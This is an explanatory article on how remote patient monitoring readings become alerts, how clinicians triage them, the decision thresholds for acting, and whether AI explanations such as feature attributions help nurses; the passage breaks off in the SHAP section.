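# AI explanations and clinicians' triage of remote patient monitoring alerts

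## How home readings become alerts that someone must triage

Remote patient monitoring means collecting health readings from patients outside hospital and having a care team review them. The patients usually have a long-term condition such as heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes or chronic lung disease. They take most of the readings themselves, with a scale, a blood pressure cuff or a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen. *An Infrastructure Framework for Remote Patient Monitoring Interventions and Research* (Claggett, Petter and colleagues, 2024) divides such systems into four components: a device collects the data, a network transmits and stores them, algorithms analyse them, and a display presents the result to a clinician.

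An alert is a message that a reading, a trend or a predicted risk may need a clinician's attention. In triage, the clinician decides how urgently the patient needs attention and what kind, from no action to an emergency admission. When AI does the analysis, the alert may include a risk score, which is the AI's estimate of the probability that the patient is getting dangerously worse, usually given as a percentage. Some systems add an explanation, which is information meant to show the clinician why the AI produced its output (for instance, that a recent weight gain accounts for most of the score).

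The usual argument for explanations is that a clinician who can see the reasons behind an alert can catch the AI's mistakes, which makes patients safer. How far that argument holds depends first on which mistakes reach the clinician and how many.

### One morning's readings

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has heart failure. Her heart pumps too weakly, so her body tends to retain fluid, and sudden weight gain can be an early sign of this. If fluid collects in her lungs, her oxygen level may fall. On Monday she weighed 82.0 kg. On Tuesday morning she weighs 83.3 kg, and her finger clip shows an oxygen level of 93%.

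*Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) and a companion design paper describe one route such readings can take. In this German trial, the scale and the finger clip sent readings by Bluetooth to a tablet in the patient's home. The tablet encrypted them and sent them over the mobile network to a telemedical centre at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The design required an average transmission time under 90 seconds. Software at the centre then checked whether oxygen saturation was below 94% and whether weight had risen by more than 1 kg in a day, 2 kg in three days or 2.5 kg in eight. It also applied limits for heart rate, heart rhythm, blood pressure and the patient's self-rated health.

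Our patient's readings have crossed two limits, so the staff would deal with her before patients whose readings crossed none. Doctors at the centre followed patients who had high levels of a blood marker at their last clinic visit, and nurses followed the rest, so her last result would determine who handled her case.

None of this shows that she is getting worse. An unexpected home reading can reflect real clinical change, natural variation, something the patient did, a mistake in using the device, a fault in the device, or several of these together (Wilkes and colleagues, 2024, *Hospital Is Not the Home*). She may have eaten a salty dinner or stepped on the scale in her shoes. Among 5,418 patients with a home blood pressure cuff, about one systolic reading in five differed from the previous day's by more than 20 mm Hg. Wilkes and colleagues work for Best Buy Health, which supplies home monitoring,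 but this figure does not make the product look better. A hospital nurse can look at the patient to see why a reading is odd, while the nurse in Berlin can only phone her and ask.

### Three ways to raise an alert

A fixed threshold applies the same limit to every patient. The alert needs no separate explanation because it includes the reading and the limit, such as a weight gain of 1.3 kg since yesterday against a limit of 1 kg. But one limit doesn't suit everyone. A man with chronic lung disease whose oxygen saturation is 91% on a good day would fall below the 94% limit every morning.

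Software can instead compare each patient's reading with that patient's recent readings. A common method is the z-score, which is today's reading minus the patient's recent average, divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of the patient's day-to-day swings). If our patient's weight has averaged 82.0 kg with a standard deviation of 0.4 kg, then 83.3 kg gives a z-score of 3.25, far outside her normal range. The man at 91% triggers no alert, which is right if he is stable but wrong if 91% was already a sign of trouble that nobody treated. A persistent abnormality becomes part of the baseline, so it no longer triggers alerts.

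The remaining approach is to use a model that predicts deterioration. In *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation in patients*, Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues (2024) used the TIM-HF2 data to build a neural network that estimates the chance of an unplanned heart failure admission within seven days. They trained it on 183,070 daily transmissions from 570 patients and tested it on 195 other patients. The model's area under the curve was 0.855, compared with 0.727 for the trial's own rules. This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen day before an admission above a randomly chosen ordinary day, so guessing would score 0.5.

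In a simulated year, reviewing only the top-ranked 10% of patients each day would have picked up 81% of admissions at least once in the week beforehand, about 10 percentage points more than the rules would have. Reviewing the top third would have picked up 95%. These results come from past data from a single trial, and Hinrichs and colleagues call for a prospective study of how such selective review affects patients.

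The ranking is better, but the home readings alone no longer explain an alert. The model combines 14 inputs, and the most influential was an estimate of the patient's underlying risk of death, calculated largely from clinic data at the start of the trial. Two patients with identical home readings can therefore get quite different scores, and a nurse looking only at the readings could not tell why.

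A fair comparison tests the methods on the same readings and reports both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of readings needing action that raise an alert, and specificity is the share of readings not needing action that raise none. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed threshold, a 30-day personal baseline and an AI agent called Sentinel on 500 home readings from 340 patients. Sentinel is a large language model that looks up the patient's history, medicines and notes before it rates a reading. It rates how urgent the situation is now, whereas the model of Hinrichs and colleagues forecasts an admission. The study compared each method's results with the majority vote of three clinicians, who reached a majority on 467 of the readings.

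| Method in Kim and colleagues | Readings rated urgent or emergency | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that clinicians also thought needed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 55.8% | 98.1% | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Patient's own baseline | 9.4% | 18.3% | 93.9% | 46.3% |
| AI agent | 33.2% | 88.5% | 85.7% | 63.9% |

The fixed threshold missed almost none of the readings that mattered, but it flagged more than half of all readings. The personal baseline flagged fewer but missed four in five of those that mattered, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the baseline treating long-standing abnormalities as normal. This was only one baseline rule, so the result does not rule out personal baselines in general.

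The agent did best overall, but it erred in both directions. It rated patients as less urgent than they were (undertriage) on 8.1% of readings and as more urgent than they were (overtriage) on 22.5%. Two physicians re-examined the 17 most extreme overtriage cases and agreed that none was a true overtriage. But they could read the agent's full reasoning as they re-graded, so it is hard to know whether the escalations were right or just well argued. Kim and colleagues work for AnsibleHealth, the monitoring company that developed the agent.

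### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good alerting method produces mostly false alerts if few readings need action. Suppose a monitoring service receives 600 readings a day, of which 12 (2%) need action, and its software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

- Of the 12 readings that need action, 90% raise an alert: about 11 true alerts, and about one patient missed.
- Of the 588 that do not, 10% raise an alert anyway: about 59 false alerts.

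The nurse's list has about 70 names on it, and about one in six is real. In general, if *p* is the share of readings that need action,

share of alerts that are real = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

Here the share of alerts that are real is 0.018 ÷ 0.116, or 15.5%. The false alerts come from the large healthy majority, so specificity matters far more than people might expect. If specificity were 99% and nothing else changed, there would be about 6 false alerts a day, and nearly two in three alerts would be real.

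The 2% is an assumption, and real figures are well above and below it. In data from Hinrichs and colleagues, only 0.6% to 0.7% of daily transmissions came in the week before a heart failure admission. At 0.7%, about one alert in 17 from the same software would be real. Clinicians in the study by Kim and colleagues thought that 22% of readings needed action within a day, and at that rate about seven alerts in ten would be real. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted, because admissions are rare but clinicians often judge that a patient needs a call by the next day. Any claim about how often alerts are false therefore needs to include a definition of a true alert.

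False alerts also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after receiving many that did not matter. This is not simply carelessness, since a nurse who dismissed all 70 alerts on the list unread would be right five times in six. But that nurse would also miss 11 patients who needed help. An explanation might help the nurse find those 11, but it cannot help the twelfth patient, whose reading raised no alert.

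### How many alerts there are

At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, a service with 600 readings a day would get about 335 urgent alerts from the fixed threshold, 199 from the AI agent and 56 from the personal baseline. These 2026 rates are based on readings from a single weekday, and the company that produced them has an interest in showing that simple thresholds produce too many alerts.

The review *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study of implanted heart devices in which an AI filter from the manufacturer Medtronic cut the alerts needing no action by 58%. It also cites an estimate that clinics using AI-enhanced implanted monitors saved 559 staff hours a year for every 600 patients. Neither figure transfers directly to a bathroom scale, because an implanted monitor records heart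 rhythm without the patient having to do anything and its false alerts have different causes.

A shorter list also does not prove that clinicians judge the remaining alerts better. In *Silencing the Monitor That Cried Wolf*, an editorial on AI-enhanced heart monitors, Reddy, Danford and Kutty (2025) note that the workload study they discuss could not address whether reviewers classify recordings more accurately when they have fewer to review. They ask for a prospective test and predict that, if it went well, clinicians would embrace even a fairly opaque algorithm. This prediction competes with the argument for explanations, since filtering out false alerts would leave clinicians with fewer mistakes to catch.

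### Two trials and what happened after the alert

An alert protects a patient only if someone responds effectively and in time. Two large heart failure trials, neither of which used an AI risk score, had different results, perhaps partly because of what happened after an alert.

The American trial, Tele-HF, reported in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010), found no benefit. It assigned 1,653 recently hospitalized patients to telemonitoring or usual care. Telemonitored patients were to phone an automated line every day and key in their weight and symptoms, and certain answers raised a flag. Staff at each patient's cardiology practice reviewed the answers on weekdays and had to contact every flagged patient and document what they did. After six months, 52.3% of the telemonitored patients had died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5%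 of those receiving usual care.

Kim and colleagues blame an overwhelming volume of data and the lack of a set procedure for responding to signals, which goes further than the original paper by Chaudhry and colleagues. The system raised 29,163 flags, with a median of 21 per patient over six months, or less than one a week. That is an average of roughly 880 for each of the 33 practices, in a study that enrolled patients from 2006 through 2009. Some practices will have had many more, but the volume does not look overwhelming. Chaudhry and colleagues say that cardiologists reviewed the flags and acted on them by adjusting medicines, advising on diet or arranging visits. Because the practices did not record these responses systematically, nobody can count them or say how quickly they came.

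Chaudhry and colleagues offer other possible reasons. Of the patients assigned to telemonitoring, 14% never used the system, and by the last week only about 55% were still calling at least three times a week. The intervention mostly gave doctors more information, and the researchers suggest it might have worked better with formal education, medication management or more contact between clinicians and patients.

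In the TIM-HF2 trial, Koehler and colleagues compared 765 monitored patients with 773 in usual care for about a year. The death rate was 7.86 per 100 person-years in the monitored group and 11.34 in the usual-care group, a reduction of about 30% (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). The Berlin centre was staffed day and night, with four physicians and five nurses working full time on the day shift and a physician on site overnight. If a day's data failed to arrive, staff contacted the patient within 24 hours. They carried out 38,694 case reviews and initiated 3,546 medication changes, while the patient's own doctor kept overall responsibility for treatment. In Tele-HF, by contrast, answers that patients keyed in on a Saturday were not reviewed until Monday, and patients were told to ring their clinicians directly about anything urgent.

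A fast response by people with the authority to treat may be what saves lives. *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, interprets TIM-HF2 this way, as a success for a model of care with a planned response. But Koehler and colleagues, who ran the trial, credit much of the benefit to better dosing of heart failure drugs and timely changes to diuretics, the drugs that clear excess fluid.

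However, the same group's earlier trial, TIM-HF, also had a specialist centre open around the clock, and its main result was neutral, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a history of the German programme. TIM-HF2 was more selective, enrolling patients with a hospital stay in the past year and no major depression. It also added monthly phone calls and patient education, so the response to alerts was only one part of the intervention. When Koehler and colleagues counted deaths up to day 393 for every patient, the hazard ratio was 0.74 and the confidence interval just crossed 1. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, in *telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, found the results persuasive but noted that the paper gave little detail about usual care and that the service would probably be expensive. The 2025 review *Non-Invasive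 Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* covered 32 trials with 13,294 patients and found inconsistent effects on deaths and heart failure readmissions.

The two trials support a more modest conclusion. In Tele-HF, people acted on the alerts, but patients did no better. A clear explanation would not have led anyone to read a Saturday alert before Monday.

### What monitoring nurses do with the list

A specially trained monitoring nurse often works through the list. Calota, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assembling the Puzzle*, observed and interviewed staff who run remote monitoring at two Dutch hospitals. The study was small, with six participants and observation at only one of the hospitals. A nurse at the larger hospital, which monitored about 2,500 patients, said the day starts with roughly 700 alerts. At a minute each, these would take nearly twelve hours to review, not counting phone calls.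 About 15% of the alerts go on to a specialist nurse, and only a few reach a physician.

The monitoring nurse whom the researchers observed handled her alerts before noon. She switched between the readings, the patient's electronic record and phone calls to patients, because none of these was enough on its own. After one call she noted that the patient felt dizzy, left the medication unchanged and asked for a colleague to check again in two days. In another case, a clinician found a note that a patient had trouble breathing in the morning. He could make little of it until he looked through earlier notes and the admission history and found a hospital stay for influenza. He concluded that the patient was probably still recovering.

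Wilkes and colleagues describe a correct alert that at first seemed false. A man in his nineties was at home with a skin infection, wearing a continuous monitor that showed low oxygen while he slept. A triage nurse phoned his caregiver, who woke him and sat him up. A finger clip then gave a normal reading, but the monitor, which averaged over a longer period, still showed a low one and so looked faulty. The detailed trace suggested sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and a sleep study confirmed it. Wilkes and colleagues doubt that the diagnosis changed the man's overall prognosis, and a count of true and false alerts has no obvious way to record that.

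Much of what the nurses need to settle an alert is not in the readings that triggered it, such as the influenza recorded in the notes. Nurses in the Dutch study were most visibly frustrated when searching for a fact in pages of free text, much of it duplicated. One complained that the record "is overloaded, showing you everything, all the time", although the information she needed varied by patient. An explanation that lists the readings behind a score would repeat what she can already see.

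## The actions clinicians choose among, and what makes a choice right

The hypothetical 70-year-old with heart failure has gained 1.3 kg overnight, and her finger clip shows an oxygen level of 93%. The nurse who opens her alert can:

- dismiss it, which closes the alert with no further step
- recheck the reading or the device, for instance by asking her to weigh herself again without shoes
- watch, which means leaving her treatment alone and looking at her readings again on a set day
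- phone her to ask about breathlessness, swelling, diet and missed tablets
- change her medication, most often the dose of her diuretic
- book a visit, where someone can examine her and take blood
- send her to emergency care.

One action often leads to another. A call may end in a higher dose of diuretic, and the nurse then watches the patient's weight for a few days to see whether it worked.

Nurses close many alerts without changing the patient's treatment. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) analysed a year of alerts from 174 patients in a blood pressure programme at a hospital in Rotterdam. The nurses handled all of a patient's alerts from one day together, in 2,101 reviews. In 77% of reviews they took only an administrative step, which had no effect on care. In the other 475 they phoned or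 messaged the patient, and 150 of these contacts (7% of all reviews) included a change of treatment.

Alerts from implanted heart devices led to treatment more often in *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm*, which covers 197 heart failure alerts. Clinicians responded to 82 of them with a specific treatment, usually a change of medication, and 31 alerts ended in a hospital admission. For about half of the alerts, the patient had no symptoms and clinicians reported no action.

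Neither set of figures shows whether the clinicians chose well. Six of the 197 alerts came from patients with signs or symptoms of heart failure, and clinicians reported no action on those either.

### Urgency and type of action

How soon a patient needs attention and what kind she needs are separate decisions. Suppose the finger clip that measures a patient's oxygen level stops working. If she has been stable for months, a replacement can go in the post. If her oxygen level was falling yesterday, someone has to get a working reading today. Two other patients may both need a call by tomorrow, but one is retaining fluid and needs more diuretic, while the other is dehydrated and needs less.

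Sentinel, the AI agent that Kim and colleagues tested, answers each question separately. It first gives every reading one of four urgency ratings.

| Sentinel's rating | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Staff contact the patient within 60 minutes |
| Urgent | Staff contact the patient within 24 hours |
| Monitor | Staff review the case within 14 days |
| Not an issue | Nothing |

Sentinel then picks one of six types of action: no action, equipment resolution, patient education, clinical review, urgent review or care coordination. These types don't specify measures such as raising a diuretic dose or calling an ambulance, so a clinician still has to decide on the treatment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only the urgency ratings, not the action types. Their results therefore help show whether Sentinel can identify patients who need a call today, but not whether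 it can distinguish a patient who needs a drug from one who needs a new scale.

### What happens after an alert in France and the Netherlands

France's national health authority, the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), proposed requirements for monitoring patients with heart failure in *Télésurveillance médicale du patient insuffisant cardiaque chronique* (2023). Under the proposal, staff must read alerts at least twice a week, and more often if the patient's condition calls for it. They must be able to tell a true alert from an artefact (a false signal caused by the device or how someone used it), and they should pass only relevant alerts to the doctor. HAS states that monitoring is not an emergency service. If a programme reads its alerts only on Mondays and Thursdays, a rating that means the patient should be contacted within 60 minutes would be of little use.

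Under the requirements, software must also raise an alert when a patient's readings stop arriving, and staff must not be able to switch that alert off. Satelia Cardio, a French system in which patients enter their weight and answer questions about symptoms, raises no alert when a patient stops answering. She may be on holiday, or she may be too ill to fill in the form. According to HAS's *SATELIA CARDIO* (2025), the system turns patients' answers into a score from 0 to 36. Scores of 12 to 20 trigger an alert with an orange icon, and scores of 21 or more trigger one with a red icon. The icon also displays the time since the patient's last answer.

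At Henri Mondor hospital near Paris, a specially trained nurse phones the patient after every confirmed alert. Sandrine Dias, a nurse there, describes the procedure in the Société Française de Cardiologie's *Télésurveillance de l’insuffisant cardiaque et protocole de coopération* (2021). To determine the next step, the nurse asks a fixed set of questions about worsening heart failure, danger signs and possible triggers, such as a salty meal, an infection or an irregular heartbeat.

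| What the nurse learns on the phone | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| Signs of a heart attack or of sudden fluid in the lungs | Directs the patient to the emergency medical service at once, then informs the cardiologist |
| Marked worsening that needs an examination | Brings the patient in for an unscheduled visit |
| Mild worsening, with less than 3 kg gained, or dehydration | Adjusts the diuretic and potassium doses by a set algorithm and orders a follow-up blood test |
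| A lapse in diet | Goes over the low-salt diet and watches the patient's weight |
| Flu, a stomach infection or another problem unrelated to heart failure | Refers the patient to a family doctor or another clinician |

Our patient's 1.3 kg could put her in any of these rows. If her ankles have swollen a little, she probably needs more diuretic, but if she ate a salty dinner, she may need only advice. The alert would be the same in both cases, and so would any explanation software generated from her readings. When Dias wrote, two full-time nurses were following about 100 patients this way and could always reach a cardiologist. The procedure is an example of how a team can organise its choices, but Dias reports no patient outcomes, so we can't tell from her account whether those choices are good.

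The right choice also depends on what a service can offer. *Building an integrated cardiogeriatric heart failure pathway for very old adults* (Esser, Maurou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Versailles whose heart failure inpatients have an average age of 87. The hospital began using Satelia Cardio in April 2023, and nurses there also phone patients after an alert. The team found that spotting deterioration early was of limited value when nobody could reassess and treat the patient quickly. In January 2025 the hospital opened a day hospital where patients can receive intravenous diuretics and go home afterwards. Before then, a nurse on the phone with a worsening patient had fewer options between advice and admission. One author works for NP Medical, the company behind Satelia Cardio.

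Two French programmes collected much the same data but responded differently to signs such as weight gain, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In OSICAT, nurses told a patient with an alert to see a family doctor and rang the next day to check that this was under way. In ETAPES, a nurse verified the alert and a cardiologist then proposed an action directly, usually a temporary increase in diuretic.

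*Structuring telemonitoring in heart failure care in The Netherlands* (Jansen, Otterspoor and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol of seven hospitals, where our patient might not have triggered an alert. A weight alert there requires a change of 1.5 kg since the last measurement or a difference of 2 kg from the patient's target. The programme monitors only weight, blood pressure and heart rate, so her oxygen level would not have triggered an alert either. When a patient does cross a limit, a nurse can send a message through the app or make a scripted call, and a standard protocol guides any increase in diuretic. If a patient keeps crossing a limit without symptoms, senior staff can change the limit. This affects many future alerts, so a mistake could do more harm than a mistake about a single reading.

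Some evidence suggests that how clinicians respond to alerts matters more than the monitoring itself. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*, a review of monitoring through implanted heart devices, cites an analysis of the OPTILINK study in which patients did better only when alerts led to appropriate medical action. But the analysis was post hoc, and patients who received a prompt response may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their health.

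### How high a risk justifies acting

A clinician can err with any action by taking it when the patient doesn't need it or by not taking it when the patient does. Let C_over be the loss from a needless action and C_under the loss from a missed one, counting harm, distress, staff time and money. Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs the action.

If the clinician acts, she pays C_over whenever the action turns out to be needless, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over. If she does nothing, her expected cost is *p* × C_under. Acting is the better choice when

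*p* × C_under > (1 − *p*) × C_over,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to measure either harm on its own. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless phone call, the threshold for calling is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A needless ambulance is much worse than a needless call because it takes a crew away from other people and may leave a frail patient waiting for hours in an emergency department. If a miss is only 4 times as bad as a needless ambulance, the threshold for sending one is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

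A patient with a 10% risk should therefore get a call but not an ambulance. For 100 such patients, phoning everyone would mean 90 needless calls but would avoid 10 misses, which are as bad as 200 needless calls. Sending everyone an ambulance would mean 90 needless journeys to avoid 10 misses, which are only as bad as 40 needless journeys.

Each action therefore has its own correct cut-off on a risk score. A nurse who phones patients at 10% risk will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten, but is still right to phone. Phoning is also right when only one alert in six on a list is real.

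The 20% threshold applies when the only alternative to an ambulance is doing nothing, but the nurse can usually phone first. Suppose a call would identify four out of five patients who need an ambulance, in time to send one, and would never send one to a patient who does not need it. If a needless call counts as a loss of 1, a needless ambulance as 5 and a miss as 20, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.2 × 20 for phoning first and (1 − *p*) × 5 for sending an ambulance straight away. Sending the ambulance straight away is then the better choice only when the risk exceeds 50%. This helps explain why the nurses at Henri Mondor phone before they do almost anything else. If the patient doesn't pick up, the threshold drops back towards 20%.

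The harm from a wrong choice varies from patient to patient. *Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* (Esser, Maurou and colleagues, 2026) proposes different responses for patients who are robust, slightly frail, frail or receiving palliative care. The proposal is based on the literature and the team's experience in Versailles, and nobody has yet tested it in a trial. For someone near the end of life who wants to stay at home, the aim is comfort, and a trip to hospital may be what they most need to avoid. If a needless admission is half as bad as a miss for a particular patient, the threshold for admitting that patient rises to a one-in-three chance that they need it. The harm also varies with workload, because on a busy morning a needless call delays one that another patient needs.

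The formula works only if the risk score is accurate and measures the right thing. Among patients with a score of 10%, about one in ten should turn out to need the action. A 10% chance of a hospital admission within seven days, the kind of risk the Berlin neural network estimates, is not the same as a 10% chance that a phone call today would help, because some admissions will happen whatever the nurse does.

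### How Sentinel compared with six clinicians

The six clinicians who graded the readings for Kim and colleagues are among the study's authors, all of whom work for AnsibleHealth, which built Sentinel and paid for the study.

The patients lived in 25 US states and had an average age of 70. Of the 500 home readings, 228 were of blood pressure, 195 of oxygen and 77 of weight. Sentinel, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took about a minute and a half and cost 34 cents per reading.

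Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded the readings on the same four-level scale, with three of the six assigned to each reading. They saw a month of charts, a list of diagnoses, a year of notes and summaries of recent calls. They could not see one another's ratings or the software's. They had no time limit, but their median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds.

The clinicians often disagreed. On average, two clinicians gave the same rating to 59.7% of readings. All three reviewers agreed on 42.8% of readings and gave three different ratings on 6.6%. One clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies, while another rated 16% as emergencies. When the clinicians rated 20 readings a second time, the least consistent physician repeated his or her earlier rating on only 11.

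Sentinel was more consistent. In a separate test on 100 readings, it gave the same rating in all five runs for 83 of them. Consistent ratings aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a fixed threshold always gives the same answer for the same reading, even when that answer is wrong.

On the 467 readings with a majority rating, Sentinel matched that rating 69.4% of the time and came within one level 95.9% of the time. It caught 23 of the 24 readings that the majority rated as emergencies. But it rated 56 readings as emergencies in total, so the majority agreed with only 41% of its emergency ratings (its precision). By the thresholds above, an average 41% chance of an emergency is ample reason to phone someone within the hour, provided there are enough staff to make the calls. Sentinel was weaker in the middle of the scale, where it rated as urgent only 45 of the 80 readings that the majority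 called urgent.

Whether Sentinel is better than a fixed threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. Of the 104 readings that the majority thought needed action within a day, Sentinel missed 12 and the threshold missed 2. Sentinel raised 52 false alerts and the threshold raised 148. Replacing the threshold with Sentinel would therefore avoid 96 false alerts but add 10 misses, so Sentinel is better only if a miss is less than 9.6 times as bad as a false alert. At the 20 to 1 ratio assumed for phone calls above, the threshold is better.

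Kim and colleagues say the agent has the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. They argue that undertriage does irreversible harm while overtriage is manageable if staff can keep up, but they never say how many false alerts they would accept to avoid one miss. The calculation also leaves out two points in the agent's favour. The fixed threshold grouped all 24 emergencies among 250 urgent readings without distinguishing them, and a nurse working through those readings may miss some of the emergencies through alert fatigue.

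The study also compared Sentinel with individual clinicians. The researchers scored each clinician against the other two reviewers of the same reading, using only readings on which those two agreed, and scored Sentinel the same way. Sentinel identified 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60.0% for the clinicians taken together. For readings that needed action within a day, the figures were 90.9% and 69.5%.

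Kim and colleagues write that the agent, Sentinel, outperformed every individual clinician on both measures, but their own results contradict this. One nurse practitioner identified 20 of the 21 readings that needed action within a day, while Sentinel identified 19. However, the nurse practitioner also rated a third of all readings too high and recognised only one of eight emergencies as an emergency. All these numbers are small, with no clinician facing more than nine emergencies. Kim and colleagues also excluded 36% to 46% of each clinician's readings because the other two reviewers disagreed about them, and these were probably the hardest ones.

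### Who decides whether the agent was right

Sentinel's measured accuracy depends on the reference standard, the judgment or outcome used to decide whether a triage decision was right. Kim and colleagues used the majority vote of clinicians who often disagreed. When they instead used the highest of the same three clinicians' ratings, Sentinel's sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 80.0% and its specificity rose from 85.7% to 92.0%.

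The majority may well have been wrong in some cases. For example, they rated a weight of 72.05 kg from an 87-year-old woman as not an issue, while Sentinel rated it urgent. She had left hospital the day before, her usual weight was between 66.75 and 68.8 kg, and she had a history of swelling and was taking diuretics. These facts were in her record, but a reviewer who spends a few seconds on a reading could easily overlook them.

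The two physicians first re-examined Sentinel's 17 most extreme escalations, those at least two levels above the majority, separately. One judged that the agent had been plainly wrong in two cases, and the other in one. After discussing the cases together, they concluded that it had not been plainly wrong in any of them.

The two physicians could see Sentinel's reasoning and knew how the original reviewers had voted. The reasoning was in effect a written argument for a more urgent rating, and nobody had written one for the lower rating. Their grades could not show whether they agreed because the reasoning cited a real weight gain or because it sounded thorough. Working separately could not solve this, because both had read the same argument.

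The final verdict is also less favourable than it sounds. The physicians classed 11 of the 17 escalations as justified and 6 as debatable, meaning that they rated the patient as more urgent than the majority had but less urgent than Sentinel had. They therefore judged Sentinel's rating too high in about a third of the cases. They re-examined only escalations, so nobody rechecked the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated lower than the majority had, where its mistakes would be the most dangerous.

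Clinicians can also agree with a rating without agreeing with the reasons for it. In one of the 17 cases, an 82-year-old woman had a blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59. Sentinel rated this an emergency, and its explanation combined her blood pressure, a sharp drop in her pulse, her other illnesses and six days without clinical contact. Both physicians agreed it was an emergency, but mainly because of the blood pressure.

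A fairer test would show some physicians the patient's record with Sentinel's reasoning and others the record alone. It would also include readings that Sentinel had rated low. If physicians who saw no reasoning approved the escalations just as often, it would be unlikely that the reasoning had persuaded the others. The same doubt about persuasion arises whenever a nurse reads an explanation and decides that the alert is right.

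Kim and colleagues considered it impracticable to trace patients' outcomes retrospectively for isolated readings, although outcomes might seem a more objective standard. Outcomes can also mislead. If a nurse phones in time and a higher dose of diuretic keeps the patient out of hospital, the alert will be classed as false if alerts are judged by admissions.

The decisions that nurses record are no more reliable. Wouters, Zwart and colleagues (2020), in *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system*, interviewed 24 nurses who assess people phoning out-of-hours clinics with a suspected heart problem. The setting differs from remote monitoring, but these nurses also use software that recommends an urgency level. The nurses listened for cues the software could not take into account, such as a caller's tone of voice or shortness of breath. When they disagreed with the recommendation,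 they might overrule it, comply with it, hand the decision to a doctor, or tinker with the system until its recommendation matched their own view. After such tinkering, the record would show the nurse and the software in agreement.

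## What an explanation of an alert says, and what clinicians make of it

Suppose a model estimates that the 70-year-old woman with heart failure has a 40% risk of getting dangerously worse, and the service raises an alert whenever the estimate is above 30%. Software can explain that estimate to the nurse in at least five ways.

| Type of explanation | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Weight gain +18 points, low oxygen +9, faster heart rate +5, steady medication use −2 |
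| Counterfactual | If her weight had not changed, the score would have been below 30% |
| Rule-based | When weight is up by more than 1 kg and oxygen is below 94%, the score is almost always above 30%, whatever the other readings |
| Highlighted data | Today's weight marked on her chart, or the words "more tired this week" marked in a nurse's note |
| Written rationale | "Rapid weight gain with low oxygen suggests that she is retaining fluid." |

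Feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score, is the most common type of explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found it in 58 of 82 studies in which people judged explanations from a working AI model. Ten studies used rules and eight used counterfactuals.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes in the inputs would have changed the output. A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to produce the output. The best-known method for finding such rules, Anchors, searches for conditions under which changes to the other inputs rarely change the output. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used Anchors on a model that predicts deterioration in hospital. One rule combined a blood lactate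 above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and the use of extra oxygen. As long as all four held, the patient would probably stay in the top 5% for risk.

Highlighting marks the words or readings that most influenced the model's output, and these can look odd. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) applied LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions around a single case, to discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. The top-ranked items included punctuation and common words with no medical meaning. Filtering these out left a more sensible list of medical terms, but if the model relied on the punctuation, the filtered list is a less accurate account of how it made its prediction.

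Three other things often appear beside a score and are easy to confuse with an explanation. A confidence figure, such as a range of 25% to 55% around the 40%, shows how uncertain the score is but not why the model produced it. A plain display of the data, such as a chart of her weight this month, would look the same whichever model produced the score, though Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues count such displays as explanations and found them in 20 studies. A recommendation, such as "phone her today", gives the nurse an action to take and may come without reasons.

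Nurses may want a recommendation more than an explanation. *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* (Nicholson, 2026) reports interviews with 15 cancer nurses about alerts that would predict worsening symptoms. The nurses wanted to know which factors such a model used. But one of them, imagining a fever warning for a patient with no signs of infection, asked what she would do with the information, which a list of contributing factors would not have told her.

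### The argument in five premises

The argument that explaining alerts protects patients depends on five premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, which means that it correctly represents how the model produced its output.
2. The clinician understands it in the time available.
3. It moves the clinician's judgment beyond what the risk score does on its own.
4. It moves clinicians to reject wrong alerts more than right ones.
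5. The changed judgment leads to better action for the patient.

An explanation might still do some good if one of these fails. For example, a misleading explanation could prompt a phone call that happens to uncover a real problem. The call would then have helped the patient, but the nurse would have learned nothing true about the AI's reasons.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility and correctness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a clinician, and an alert is correct if the patient needs attention. The three don't always occur together, as the example of the 40% score shows.

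### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, satisfies the identity

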